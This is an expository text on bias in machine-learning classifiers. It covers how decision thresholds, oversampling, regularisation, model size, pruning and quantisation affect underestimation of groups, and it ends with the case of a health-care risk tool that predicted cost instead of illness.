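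In general, let p(x) be the true chance of success for someone with inputs x. Predicting yes is right with probability p(x) and predicting no is right with probability 1 − p(x), so accuracy is highest when the model predicts yes only if p(x) is above ½. The best possible model's underestimation score is then

(share of the group with p(x) above ½) / (average of p(x) in the group)

and the top and bottom of this fraction have no reason to be equal. If half the group have a 0.6 chance and half have a 0.1 chance, the true rate is 35%, but the rule admits 50%. The score is 1.43, so the same perfect model now over-predicts.

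Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, proved a general version of this result. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it gives a 0.3 chance of success do succeed. They showed that even a calibrated model can give the wrong totals when each person is assigned the most likely label. The excess for any label is at most the model's average error, so it is guaranteed to disappear only when the predictions are perfect.

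The size of the effect depends on how well the inputs separate the two outcomes. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for the best possible classifier when the inputs are independent and follow bell curves. The underestimation scores in the table come from this formula. Separation is the distance between the average successful person and the average unsuccessful one, in standard deviations.

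| Separation | 40% succeed | 25% succeed | 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The classifier in this table uses the true distributions, so it cannot underfit, yet it shows the same pattern as the simulated admissions. Adding noise to the inputs lowers the score by reducing the separation, and making success rarer also lowers it. A group with a lower success rate gets a lower score than everyone else, provided the model can identify its members. Three of the four factors can therefore cause under-prediction without underfitting.

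### Does underfitting explain the results?

The fourth factor, regularisation, does work through underfitting, but its effect also depends on the threshold. A strong penalty on the weights of a logistic regression reduces the influence of every input, so all the applicants' probabilities move towards the overall admission rate. If that rate is 20%, the probabilities gather around 0.2 and the model admits almost nobody. If it were 80%, the same penalty would make the model admit almost everyone. Whether an underfitted model predicts too many successes or too few therefore depends on whether the overall rate is above or below the threshold. The small tree that under-predicted reoffending in the ProPublica records fits this account.

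Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, changed the threshold but kept the same classifier. Their model detects which of 19 human values, such as security or achievement, a sentence appeals to, and they compared its counts with expert labels for 14,569 sentences. With the usual threshold of one half, the model counted 39% fewer mentions than the experts. With a threshold tuned for F1, a standard score that balances missed labels against false ones, it counted 28% more. They then set each value's threshold so that the model flagged it as often as the experts had in a separate set of texts. The total came within 1% of the experts' total, and the F1 score stayed the same. All three counts came from the same probabilities, so underfitting cannot explain the differences.

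The threshold is not the only cause of bias. Leino and colleagues also studied data with two equally common outcomes, where the best possible classifier has no reason to favour either. Logistic regression trained by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of adjusting weights, still over-predicted one outcome when many weak features pointed towards it, because the method gave those features too much weight. The bias shrank with more training records, which is broadly consistent with Kamishima and colleagues' 2012 definition of underestimation. Removing the overweighted features reduced the bias without reducing accuracy, and in an image classifier trained to label faces as attractive, it removed 95% of the bias.

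A developer can separate the two causes by comparing the average predicted probability in a group with the group's recorded rate. If the two match, the under-prediction comes from the threshold, but if the average is too low, it comes from the model itself. Dong and colleagues did this with a commercial US voter file containing race labels predicted from data such as name and address. In North Carolina, where voters also report their own race, the file's labels contained 28.2% fewer African-American voters than the self-reports. The model's low probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of the shortfall, and choosing the most likely label for each person accounted for the other 11.9.

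Dong and colleagues removed the second part by choosing all the labels together so that the totals matched the sums of the probabilities. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 84.1% because the inputs were informative. By contrast, in the group where everyone has a 0.3 chance, matching the total would lower accuracy from 70% to 58%.

Blanzeisky and Cunningham's four tests report scores only for yes-or-no predictions, so they don't show how much each cause contributed to the under-prediction. The threshold may still be one of the causes, even though the classifiers were tuned for balanced accuracy. *Under-bagging Nearest Neighbors for Imbalanced Classification* (2021) explains that the best threshold for balanced accuracy is the share of people with the positive outcome. If 20% of applicants get in, the best rule by this standard admits anyone with more than a 0.2 chance, which would tend to over-predict.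 The classifiers under-predicted instead, probably because tuning changed their settings but left the software's default threshold of one half in place.

### Calibration and equalised odds

Blanzeisky's doctoral thesis, *Underestimation Bias in Machine Learning* (2024), comes close to the same point when it compares underestimation with other fairness measures. It finds that underestimation resembles calibration within groups, since both measure how well predictions match actual outcomes. But calibration concerns a model's probabilities, while underestimation concerns only its yes-or-no labels. The thesis still attributes underestimation to limited training data and restricted model capacity, but the 0.3 example has neither problem. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated and more data or capacity would not improve them, yet its underestimation score is 0.

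The thesis also compares underestimation with equalised odds, which requires two groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. It finds that the two measures are related but can give different results, because underestimation is less closely tied to accuracy. In an example from Yeste and Rosso, an outcome occurs in 14% of one group and 6% of another. In both groups, a classifier finds half of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it satisfies equalised odds. It flags 11.3% of the first group and 7.7% of the second, which gives underestimation scores of 0.81 and 1.28.

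In this example the classifier over-predicts the outcome for the group in which it is rarer, the reverse of what happened in the admissions tests. Whenever the error rates are equal, the group with the lower recorded rate gets a score at least as high as the other group's. So if the low-rate group has the lower score, the model's error rates must differ between the groups, and it also fails equalised odds. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. For example, a model could be perfect for one group and pick the right number of people at random from the other, which would give both groups a score of 1 even though the model would be useless for the second.

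### Three ways to invent an admitted applicant

Blanzeisky and Cunningham consider more data the most obvious fix, but it is hard to know how much a developer would need. They first tried accounting for underestimation when choosing a model's settings, which improved the score by only 2%. They then added invented records of admitted applicants from the disadvantaged group, and compared three methods.

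Interpolation adapts SMOTE, a popular technique from 2002 for adding examples of a rare outcome. The program picks a real admitted applicant from the disadvantaged group, finds similar admitted applicants and chooses one at random. It then creates a new record at a random point between the two, so applicants with SAT scores of 1,100 and 1,200 might produce a record with a score of 1,130. The researchers kept only the new records that belonged to the disadvantaged group.

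The program copies the record of an admitted applicant from the favoured group and changes only the group, to "disadvantaged", so the SAT score stays the same. The researchers call the copy a counterfactual, but a true counterfactual would probably have a lower SAT score, because group membership affects SAT scores in this simulation.

To relabel, the program copies the record of a rejected applicant from the disadvantaged group and changes "rejected" to "admitted" in the copy. The original stays in the data, so the model trains on two records that are identical except for the outcome.

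In a first test with a neural network, the researchers added enough records to double the number of admitted disadvantaged applicants. Copying and relabelling did best in almost every combination of class imbalance and group scarcity, but overshot in extreme cases. With copying, the underestimation score ranged from 0.21 to 3.3 depending on the make-up of the data.

The researchers then used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data as a check, to choose how many records to add. They tried this on one version of the data, in which 20% of applicants were admitted and the feature incidence was 45%. Copying and relabelling both brought the score close to 1, and copying also raised balanced accuracy from 60.3% to 62.8%. Interpolation made little difference. The test was fairly easy, since the disadvantaged group was close to parity at 45% incidence.

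On the census income and ProPublica records, all three methods reduced underestimation, though none was best in every case. Copying overshot by about 10% on the census data but improved balanced accuracy on both datasets.

### Searching for accuracy and a good score together

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes what the training process looks for. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each of which reduces a smooth measure of error. The underestimation score isn't smooth, because it changes only when somebody's probability crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. In *Using Pareto Simulated Annealing to Address Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning*, Blanzeisky and Cunningham therefore used a method that searches partly at random. It works as follows:

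1. Start with a few models with random weights.
2. Change one weight slightly at random.
3. Keep the new model if it is better. If it is worse, keep it with a probability that depends on how much worse it is and on a number called the temperature.
4. Lower the temperature gradually, so that the search accepts fewer and fewer bad changes.
5. From all the models found, keep the Pareto set, which consists of the models that no other model beats on one aim without being worse on the other.

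Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from solutions that are better than their neighbours but not the best available. The first version of the method, from 2021, aimed for high balanced accuracy and an underestimation score of 1. It used logistic regression on the census data, the ProPublica data and a simulated dataset of 5,000 records, and the researchers report near-perfect underestimation scores with good balanced accuracy.

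A 2022 journal version by Blanzeisky and Cunningham added a fourth dataset and a small neural network. It replaced the two aims with plain accuracy and the underestimation index, which compares the whole table of outcomes by group. A typical run examined between 100,000 and 500,000 models. On three of the four datasets, logistic regression reached an index of 0 on the training data with a 1% to 2% loss in accuracy, and the loss did not appear on the test data. No model reached 0 on Adult, the census dataset. On the Adult test data, logistic regression over-predicted high incomes for women, and the neural network under-predicted them by a wide margin.

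The journal version also shows why the index is a poor guide to how one group is doing. Ordinary logistic regression had nearly the same index on Adult (0.09) as on the ProPublica data (0.08), but its underestimation scores for the groups of interest were 0.28 on Adult and 0.65 on ProPublica. The Adult score is also much lower than the roughly 0.6 that Kamishima and colleagues' 2017 results imply for logistic regression. Blanzeisky and Cunningham had removed every categorical input except sex, so their model could not use inputs such as occupation. The two studies differ in other ways, but weaker inputs should lower the score.

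Across the models that Blanzeisky and Cunningham's search examined on a simulated dataset, accuracy and the underestimation index had a correlation of −0.995. A lower index means less underestimation, so this suggests that the more accurate models usually underestimated less. Blanzeisky and Cunningham cite the correlation to show that high accuracy and low underestimation are conflicting aims, but the aims conflicted only among the best models, where slightly higher accuracy came with slightly more underestimation.

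The search may also be more elaborate than the problem requires. In a logistic regression, changing the constant term has the same effect as moving the threshold for everyone, and changing the weight on the sensitive attribute has the same effect as moving it for one group. Adjusting these two numbers would be enough to match both groups' recorded rates closely on the training data, so the failure to reach 0 on Adult is probably due to the search rather than a limit of the model.

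### Curing the algorithm or changing the data?

Adding invented records can have the same effect as lowering the threshold. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves that adding successful records for one group, drawn from that group's real distribution, can only raise the predicted odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 0.3 chance is odds of 3 to 7. With higher predicted odds, an ideal model still accepts everyone it accepted before, along with some people it had rejected.

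If the model has access to group membership, multiplying the group's successful records by k multiplies its members' odds by k. A model trained on the enlarged data then predicts success for any member whose true chance is above 1/(1 + k). Doubling the successful records therefore has the same effect as lowering the group's threshold from ½ to ⅓. This method can give very coarse control. If everyone in the group has a 0.3 chance of success, doubling the records changes no decisions and leaves the score at 0, but multiplying them by 2.4 moves everyone past the threshold and raises the score to 3.3.

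Relabelling is also equivalent to lowering the threshold. If the program relabels copies of a fraction c of the disadvantaged group's rejected applicants, every member's odds rise by c, and the effective threshold falls to (1 − c)/(2 − c). With c at one half, the threshold is again ⅓. With c at 1, the highest value the researchers allowed, it is 0 and the model admits the whole group. By contrast, copying applicants from the favoured group raises the odds most for high-scoring members of the disadvantaged group, because the copies have the favoured group's higher SAT scores. This may be why copying improved balanced accuracy.

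The same arithmetic may explain why interpolation did so little in the tuned test. The researchers let it add only enough records to equalise the number of admitted applicants in the two groups. Of the 3,500 training records, 20% were admitted, 315 from the disadvantaged group and 385 from the other, so interpolation could add at most 70. Adding all 70 would lower the threshold only to about 0.45, whereas relabelling could add more than 1,400 records. The comparison therefore doesn't show that interpolation is a worse method.

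So inventing favourable records changes the data to offset the effect of the algorithm and its threshold. The model matches the real admission rate because it was trained on an inflated one, so its probabilities are too high. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the original SMOTE technique and similarly finds that it mainly shifts the balance between missed cases and false alarms, which a tuned threshold can do without distorting the probabilities. In the paper's own comparison, SMOTE made the probabilities less accurate in 470 of 636 combinations of dataset and learning method.

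Medical data give the same result. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained risk models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, after using SMOTE or simpler resampling to make both outcomes equally common. The models became no better at ranking patients by risk, and their probabilities became less accurate. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), however, finds that SMOTE only slightly damages the probabilities from groups of decision trees, and that recalibrating the model afterwards repairs the damage. But recalibration would lower the probabilities again, and with a threshold of one half the under-prediction would return.

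These studies balanced outcomes across everyone rather than within one group, so they are indirect evidence about fairness. Intharah and colleagues consider the effect of oversampling on fairness unsettled. In a search of medical research, they found five studies that compared gaps between groups with and without oversampling. Four reported smaller gaps with it, and one had mixed results.

Whether an invented record is false also depends on the original labels. The simulated labels are correct by construction, so every relabelled applicant is a deliberate error. In a bank's records, some rejected applicants would have repaid, but the program picks applicants at random, so relabelling could correct a few of them only by luck. In the ProPublica records, the model under-predicts reoffending, so relabelling presumably means recording white defendants as reoffenders even though they were not rearrested.

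None of the three methods targets negative legacy. Tuning stops adding records once the model matches the recorded rate, even if past discrimination made that rate too low.

A developer who needs only yes-or-no decisions could set a separate threshold for each group instead of inventing records. Blanzeisky and Cunningham list this option but report no test of it. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) tested it on two financial datasets and found that separate thresholds gave better balanced accuracy than oversampling, both overall and for the worst-off group. Separate thresholds use the sensitive attribute openly, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. The paper argues for tightly regulated access to such attributes instead of blanket bans. Invented records can produce much the same difference in treatment, but in a way that is harder for auditors to detect.

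## Model size, regularisation and pruning: different bias from the same data

Two models trained on the same records often differ in bias, so the data can't be its only source. In the admissions simulation, stronger regularisation made classifiers under-predict more on the same applicants. Model size, training time and compression can also change how a model treats a group. Most of the evidence on these choices concerns error gaps, which are differences between groups in how often or how badly a model is wrong. The underestimation score is based on rates of positive predictions, and it can move in the opposite direction from error gaps.

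### One shared model or two separate ones

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, worked out mathematically when ridge regression amplifies bias. Ridge regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. It chooses the weights that minimise

average squared error + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

so a larger λ means stronger regularisation. Some groups are harder to predict than others whatever the model, so the researchers needed a baseline. They took the gap in error between two separate models, each trained and tested on one group, and compared it with the gap under a single model trained on everyone:

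- separate gap = |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|
- shared gap = |R₂(f) − R₁(f)|
- amplification = shared gap / separate gap

Here f₁ and f₂ are the separate models and f is the shared one. Rₛ is the expected squared difference between a model's predictions for group s and the true values without noise. Sharing a model widens the gap if the ratio is above 1 and narrows it if the ratio is below 1.

The theory predicts ratios above 1 even when the groups are equally large and no feature is misleading, which Bell and Sagun had observed in experiments in 2023. Suppose, for example, that the outcome equals the feature in group A and twice the feature in group B, with no noise and plenty of records. Separate models learn the slopes 1 and 2 and make no errors. A shared model without group membership as an input must use one slope for both groups. If the feature averages 0 in both groups but has a variance of 2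 in group A and 1 in group B, the best shared slope is 4/3, closer to group A's, because records far from the average affect the fit more. The mean squared error is then 0.22 for group A and 0.44 for group B.

The shared model in this example underfits because a single slope can't represent both patterns. Overfitting can also widen the gap. A model with about as many adjustable weights as training records can only just fit every record exactly, including the noise, and doing so requires extreme weights. Its errors on new cases rise sharply at that point, especially for the group whose features vary more. The shared model reaches this point when its weights match the total number of records, while each separate model reaches it at half that size because it has half the records. In data with more features than records, the ratio therefore peaks at the larger size and falls below 1 at the smaller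 one. The ratio thus reflects both the effect of mixing the groups and how much data each model had.

### Regularisation, training time and size

Subramonian and colleagues varied the penalty λ and the number of weights, using two groups of equal size and three features for every four records. They treated training for time t as equivalent to a penalty of 1/t, which is a reasonable approximation for simple models. The table shows the resulting amplification ratios.

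| | Strong penalty or short training | Weak penalty or long training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer weights than records | About 1 | Usually below 1 |
| More weights than records | About 1 | Usually above 1 |

When the two numbers were close, the ratio fell below 1 and then rose above it as the penalty weakened. The researchers suggest choosing a penalty or a stopping time that balances overall error against amplification.

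Regularisation reduced amplification in the larger models but made under-prediction worse in the admissions simulation. These results are compatible because regularisation can prevent amplification, as this theory defines it, and cause underestimation at the same time. Under a very strong penalty, every weight is close to 0, so the shared and separate models all predict nearly 0 for everyone. Their gaps in error are the same and the ratio is 1, although none of the models has learned anything. A ratio of 1 therefore doesn't mean that a model is fair or even useful. If success were rare, a classifier regularised that far would accept nobody, and its underestimation score would be 0.

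Making the model larger doesn't reliably help either. When there are fewer features than records, the shared model's gap shrinks as the model grows but levels off above zero. When there are more features than records, the largest models have a ratio above 1. Amplification is especially strong when the numbers of features and records are about equal.

The team also tested the theory on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green at random. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the colours served as the two groups. They gave wrong labels to 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones, then trained a separate neural network on each colour and a shared network on both. The separate networks had a large gap in error because the green one had learned from much worse labels. The shared network had a small gap because what it learned from the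 red digits also applied to the green ones. The ratio of the shared network's gap to the separate networks' gap was below 1, as the theory predicts for groups that differ only in label noise.

This is the theory's most realistic test, and it confirms a prediction that sharing a model narrows the gap. The evidence that sharing widens it comes from artificial data built to fit the theory's assumptions. The test also suggests that a shared model can dilute negative legacy when one group has more random labelling errors. Sharing would probably not help if the errors all went the same way. If assessors had marked most green digits as low, for example, the network could learn to associate green with low.

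### Larger models and rare exceptions

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds for most of the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, gender is spuriously correlated with hair colour. Most of the blond people are women, so a model can guess hair colour fairly well from signs of gender.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in these photographs. They used reweighting, which gives some training records more influence than others, so that each combination of gender and hair colour counted equally. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst-off group. The largest networks made no errors on the training data, but their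 error rate on the worst-off group, blond men, was above 60%. Average error fell as the networks grew. The researchers saw the same pattern with pictures of water birds and land birds, where the background was the spurious feature. A small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the best of the models large enough to fit the training data perfectly had a worst-group error of 42.4%.

The researchers attribute this to large models' ability to memorise exceptions. If a small network relied on gender, it would misclassify the blond men in its training data, and reweighting increases the penalty for those errors. Training therefore pushes it towards features of the hair itself. A large network can use gender for most pictures and memorise the exceptions. It then makes no training errors but misclassifies new pictures of blond men.

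Without reweighting, both small and large models did badly on the worst-off group. Stronger regularisation lowered the worst-group error of large models but raised their average error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off, which implies that relying on a spurious feature can make a model more accurate on new data with the same correlation. A developer who chooses a model's size or regularisation strength by average accuracy therefore has no reason to avoid the spurious feature.

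Neither small nor large models avoid bias by default. A small or heavily regularised model may be unable to represent a pattern found in few people, while a large one may memorise those people without learning anything that applies to others like them.

### What pruning removes

Pruning reduces the computing resources needed to run a trained network by setting many of its weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores each with less precision. Blanzeisky and Cunningham connect the effects of pruning on bias with those of regularisation, which also limits what a model can represent.

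In experiments from Google, reported in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from chance variation between training runs. They used ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "canoe" and "rock crab". For each class, they tested whether pruning had changed accuracy significantly more or less than it had changed accuracy overall.

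| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 |
| 16-bit quantisation | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit quantisation (two methods) | 76.1–76.5% | 119–144 |

The test used a 5% significance level, so chance alone would make about 50 of the 1,000 classes appear affected. The numbers of affected classes for 30% pruning and 16-bit quantisation are barely above that. Heavier pruning clearly had uneven effects, and the classes that lost accuracy relative to the average lost much more than the others gained.

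In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) compared the effects of pruning on men and women rather than on object classes. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but false positives (people wrongly labelled as blond) rose by 49.5% among men and 6.3% among women. The researchers concluded that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes" to preserve overall accuracy.

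The percentages compare each group with its own starting point, and men started with very few false positives, so the table converts the percentages back into rates. The underestimation scores are estimates calculated from the other three rows.

| | Men, unpruned | Men, 95% pruned | Women, unpruned | Women, 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond people labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
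| Blond people missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Underestimation score | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

After pruning, the share of blond people the network missed rose by about 8 percentage points among women and 5 among men. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both. By these figures, pruning did not mainly harm men, and the conclusion that it did depends on the relative change in false positives.

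The result differs again on the underestimation score, which fell for women, as the comparison with regularisation would suggest, but rose for men. Pruned networks missed more blond men, but they also labelled more non-blond men as blond, so the total labelled as blond came closer to the recorded number. This rise isn't an improvement for anyone, because the score doesn't measure whether the labels are correct. About half the men labelled as blond really were before pruning, and just over a third were afterwards.

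*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) proposes a reason why some groups lose more. A group's gradient shows how quickly its average error changes when the weights change, and in the paper's tests on pictures of faces, groups with larger gradients before pruning lost more accuracy. Small groups can easily have large gradients. Ordinary training without a penalty settles where the groups' gradients, multiplied by their shares of the data, cancel out. If a minority makes up a tenth of the data, then

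0.9 × (majority gradient) + 0.1 × (minority gradient) = 0

so the minority's gradient is nine times as large, unless both are zero because the model fits everyone perfectly. Removing weights can then change the minority's error far more than the majority's.

### Later tests on images, speech and text

Careful pruning may avoid most of the harm. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, also used CelebA and trained networks to predict all 40 of its labels, such as "smiling" and "wearing necktie". They could remove 90% to 95% of the weights without significantly increasing any of their measures of bias, and accuracy rose slightly. They attribute their better accuracy to longer training and to removing the smallest weights across the whole network instead of a fixed share from each layer.

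Their main measure of bias amplification compares shares of people. For a trait that is more common in one group, it is

(that group's share of the people predicted to have the trait) − (its share of the people recorded as having it)

In the earlier bank example, majority applicants received 300 of the model's 420 approvals (71%) but made up 300 of the 500 good borrowers in the records (60%), so amplification by this measure is 0.11. Now suppose a model approved only half of the recorded good borrowers in each group, 150 from the majority and 100 from the minority. The majority's share would still be 60%, so amplification would be 0, and the Calders–Verwer score would shrink from 0.10 in the records to 0.05. The underestimation score would be 0.50 in both groups. The share-based measure does not detect under-prediction that affects both groups equally.

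Iofinova and colleagues measured that general under-prediction separately. For each label, they divided the number of people predicted to have the rarer value by the number recorded with it, which amounts to an underestimation score for the whole population. The average was 0.90 for unpruned networks and 0.81 after they removed 99.5% of the weights. Over the same range, the average calibration error fell from 0.054 to 0.013, and more of the networks' probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9. The threshold effect would produce this combination of better-calibrated probabilities and less accurate counts.

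The researchers' remedy fits that explanation. They set a new threshold for each label, the same for every group, so that each label's predicted total matched its recorded total on separate data. This reduced bias amplification at every level of pruning and almost eliminated it in networks with up to 90% of their weights removed.

In the same experiments, whether a network was trained on one label or on all 40 together mattered more than pruning. For "oval face", the network trained on all 40 labels had a score of 0.84 and amplification by gender of 0.04, while the network trained on that label alone had a score of 0.52 and amplification of 0.15. Both networks were trained on the same pictures and the same "oval face" labels. The researchers suggest that predicting many labels at once gives a network a more robust set of internal features.

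Speech recognition is a less reassuring case. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) joined Whisper, a speech recognition model, to a language model. They removed Whisper's top layers two at a time and retrained the connection between the two models after each cut. They then measured the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words, on 26,417 recordings from speakers of known ethnicity.

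| Layers removed (of 32) | All speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

The first cut improved the overall figure but made the system worse for Black speakers, so a developer who checked only the overall figure would have seen an improvement. However, Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, and the 0.9-point rise could be within the variation between training runs, which Hooker and colleagues averaged out by using 30 networks. The increase after eight layers were removed is much too large to be explained by that variation. Whether that increase counts as amplification depends on the measure, because the gap between the groups nearly doubled in points but the ratio of their error rates fell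 slightly. On Common Voice, another set of recordings, speakers with Indian and other South Asian accents had about 1.4 times the error rate of speakers with US accents both before and after pruning.

Results for language models are also mixed. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) quantised four models in seven ways each. One of their tests is close to underestimation because it compares rates of positive predictions. The models read descriptions based on Adult census records and answered whether each person had a high income, and the researchers measured the gap between the shares of yes answers for men and women. The gap grew in 19 of the 28 comparisons and shrank in 7, but only six of the increases and three of the decreases were statistically significant. One Llama model had a gap of 6.1 points before quantisation, which one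 method raised to 13.8 at 8 bits but lowered to 0.2 at 4 bits, so stronger compression didn't mean more bias.

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that quantisation makes generated answers less fair. In another test, models could choose between people from different groups or decline to choose, and heavily quantised models declined less often. But across 70 hypothetical decisions, the differences between groups in the probability of a yes answer changed by less than 2 points. *Less Is More?* (2025), a study of pruned language models that summarise people's opinions, found that removing more weights could make the summaries less fair while their measured quality held up, and that the pruning method mattered more than the sample text used to decide which weights to remove.

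### Is bias a data problem?

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, argues that a model's design contributes to bias as well as its data. Some designs do more harm than others with the same records, and changing the design can be less work than collecting comprehensive data. Besides compression, Hooker discusses the length of training and differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. Both can change accuracy for groups with few records.

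Hooker also doubts that developers can rely on repairing the data. *Bias in the Machine?*, a paper on AI ethics, summarises her view that such repairs require developers to know in advance which sensitive attributes will matter and to have complete, reliable records of them. In practice, developers rarely have that knowledge or those records.

One can still argue that the model is only reacting to an imbalance in the records, and Sagawa and colleagues' simulation supports this. When 90% of the 3,000 training records followed the spurious correlation, large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When only half the records followed it, large models did better than every small one. On the real images, a large model trained on a balanced subset of less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. Hooker and colleagues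 also linked their results for men to the scarcity of blond men in CelebA.

Balancing group sizes isn't always enough. In Subramonian and colleagues' theory, a shared model can widen the gap between groups of equal size if their features vary by different amounts or relate differently to the outcome. If the groups were alike in every respect, no gap would be expected. The data and the model can therefore both contribute, because the gap requires some difference between the groups in the data, but the model determines how large it is.

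Some design changes still require records of sensitive attributes. In Sagawa and colleagues' study, small networks protected blond men only with reweighting, which requires the gender of everyone in the training data. Neither Iofinova and colleagues' thresholds nor pruning fewer weights requires such records, but a developer would still need them to check whether either remedy had worked for a particular group.

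Nearly all these experiments also treat the recorded labels as correct. In the 2019 study, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine a sample of ImageNet photographs. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the photographs on which pruning had changed the networks' usual answer, compared with 9% of the others. When a pruned network's answer differs from one of those labels, its measured accuracy falls even if the answer is right.

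## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A label can be recorded accurately and still be the wrong thing to predict. Many US health systems have used a commercial tool to find patients who need extra care. Its manufacturer trained it to predict how much each patient would cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that this label led the tool to pass over Black patients who were sicker than some of the White patients it selected. The tool reproduced its training data closely, so this is a case of negative legacy with almost no underestimation.

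### How the tool selected patients

Care management programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use risk-scoring tools to decide whom to enrol, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

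The tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied calculates its scores from the previous year's insurance claims, which include each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It does not use race. The label is the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

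Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial tool works, but this team had the tool's inputs and scores, along with data on the patients' later costs and health. The data covered 49,618 insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At a given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, worse kidney function and higher cholesterol. Using earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that a difference in diabetes severity this large implies a 30% difference in mortality.

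To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation in which they compared White patients above the threshold with Black patients below it and swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the next pair were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

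No health system has achieved that change. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the 46.5% is a modelled result from a single institution. The method also raises the figure. The researchers measured illness by the conditions patients had in the year the tool was predicting, which no tool could know in advance. The exchanges added only Black patients, so very sick White patients below the threshold stayed out. A rule that ranked everyone by illness would select some of them too, and the Black share would probably be lower than 46.5%.

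Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the bias. Black patients made up 12% of the records and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the tool selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. It therefore favoured Black patients by either the Calders–Verwer score or the four-fifths rule. An auditor would find the bias only by also considering how ill the patients were. Black patients averaged 1.9 active illnesses and White patients 1.2, so a tool that selected by need would have chosen an even larger share of Black patients.

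### Accurate predictions of the wrong quantity

Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that they received less care before their illnesses became serious.

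Lack of insurance can't explain the difference, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poverty as one cause, since poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and poverty in the United States is correlated with race. They also suggest that race can affect care directly, through doctors' perceptions of Black patients or through patients' distrust of the health system. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

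The tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Black patients cost 3% to 4% more than White patients with the same score, so the tool slightly under-predicted their spending. Correcting this would have done little to reduce the 26% difference in chronic conditions.

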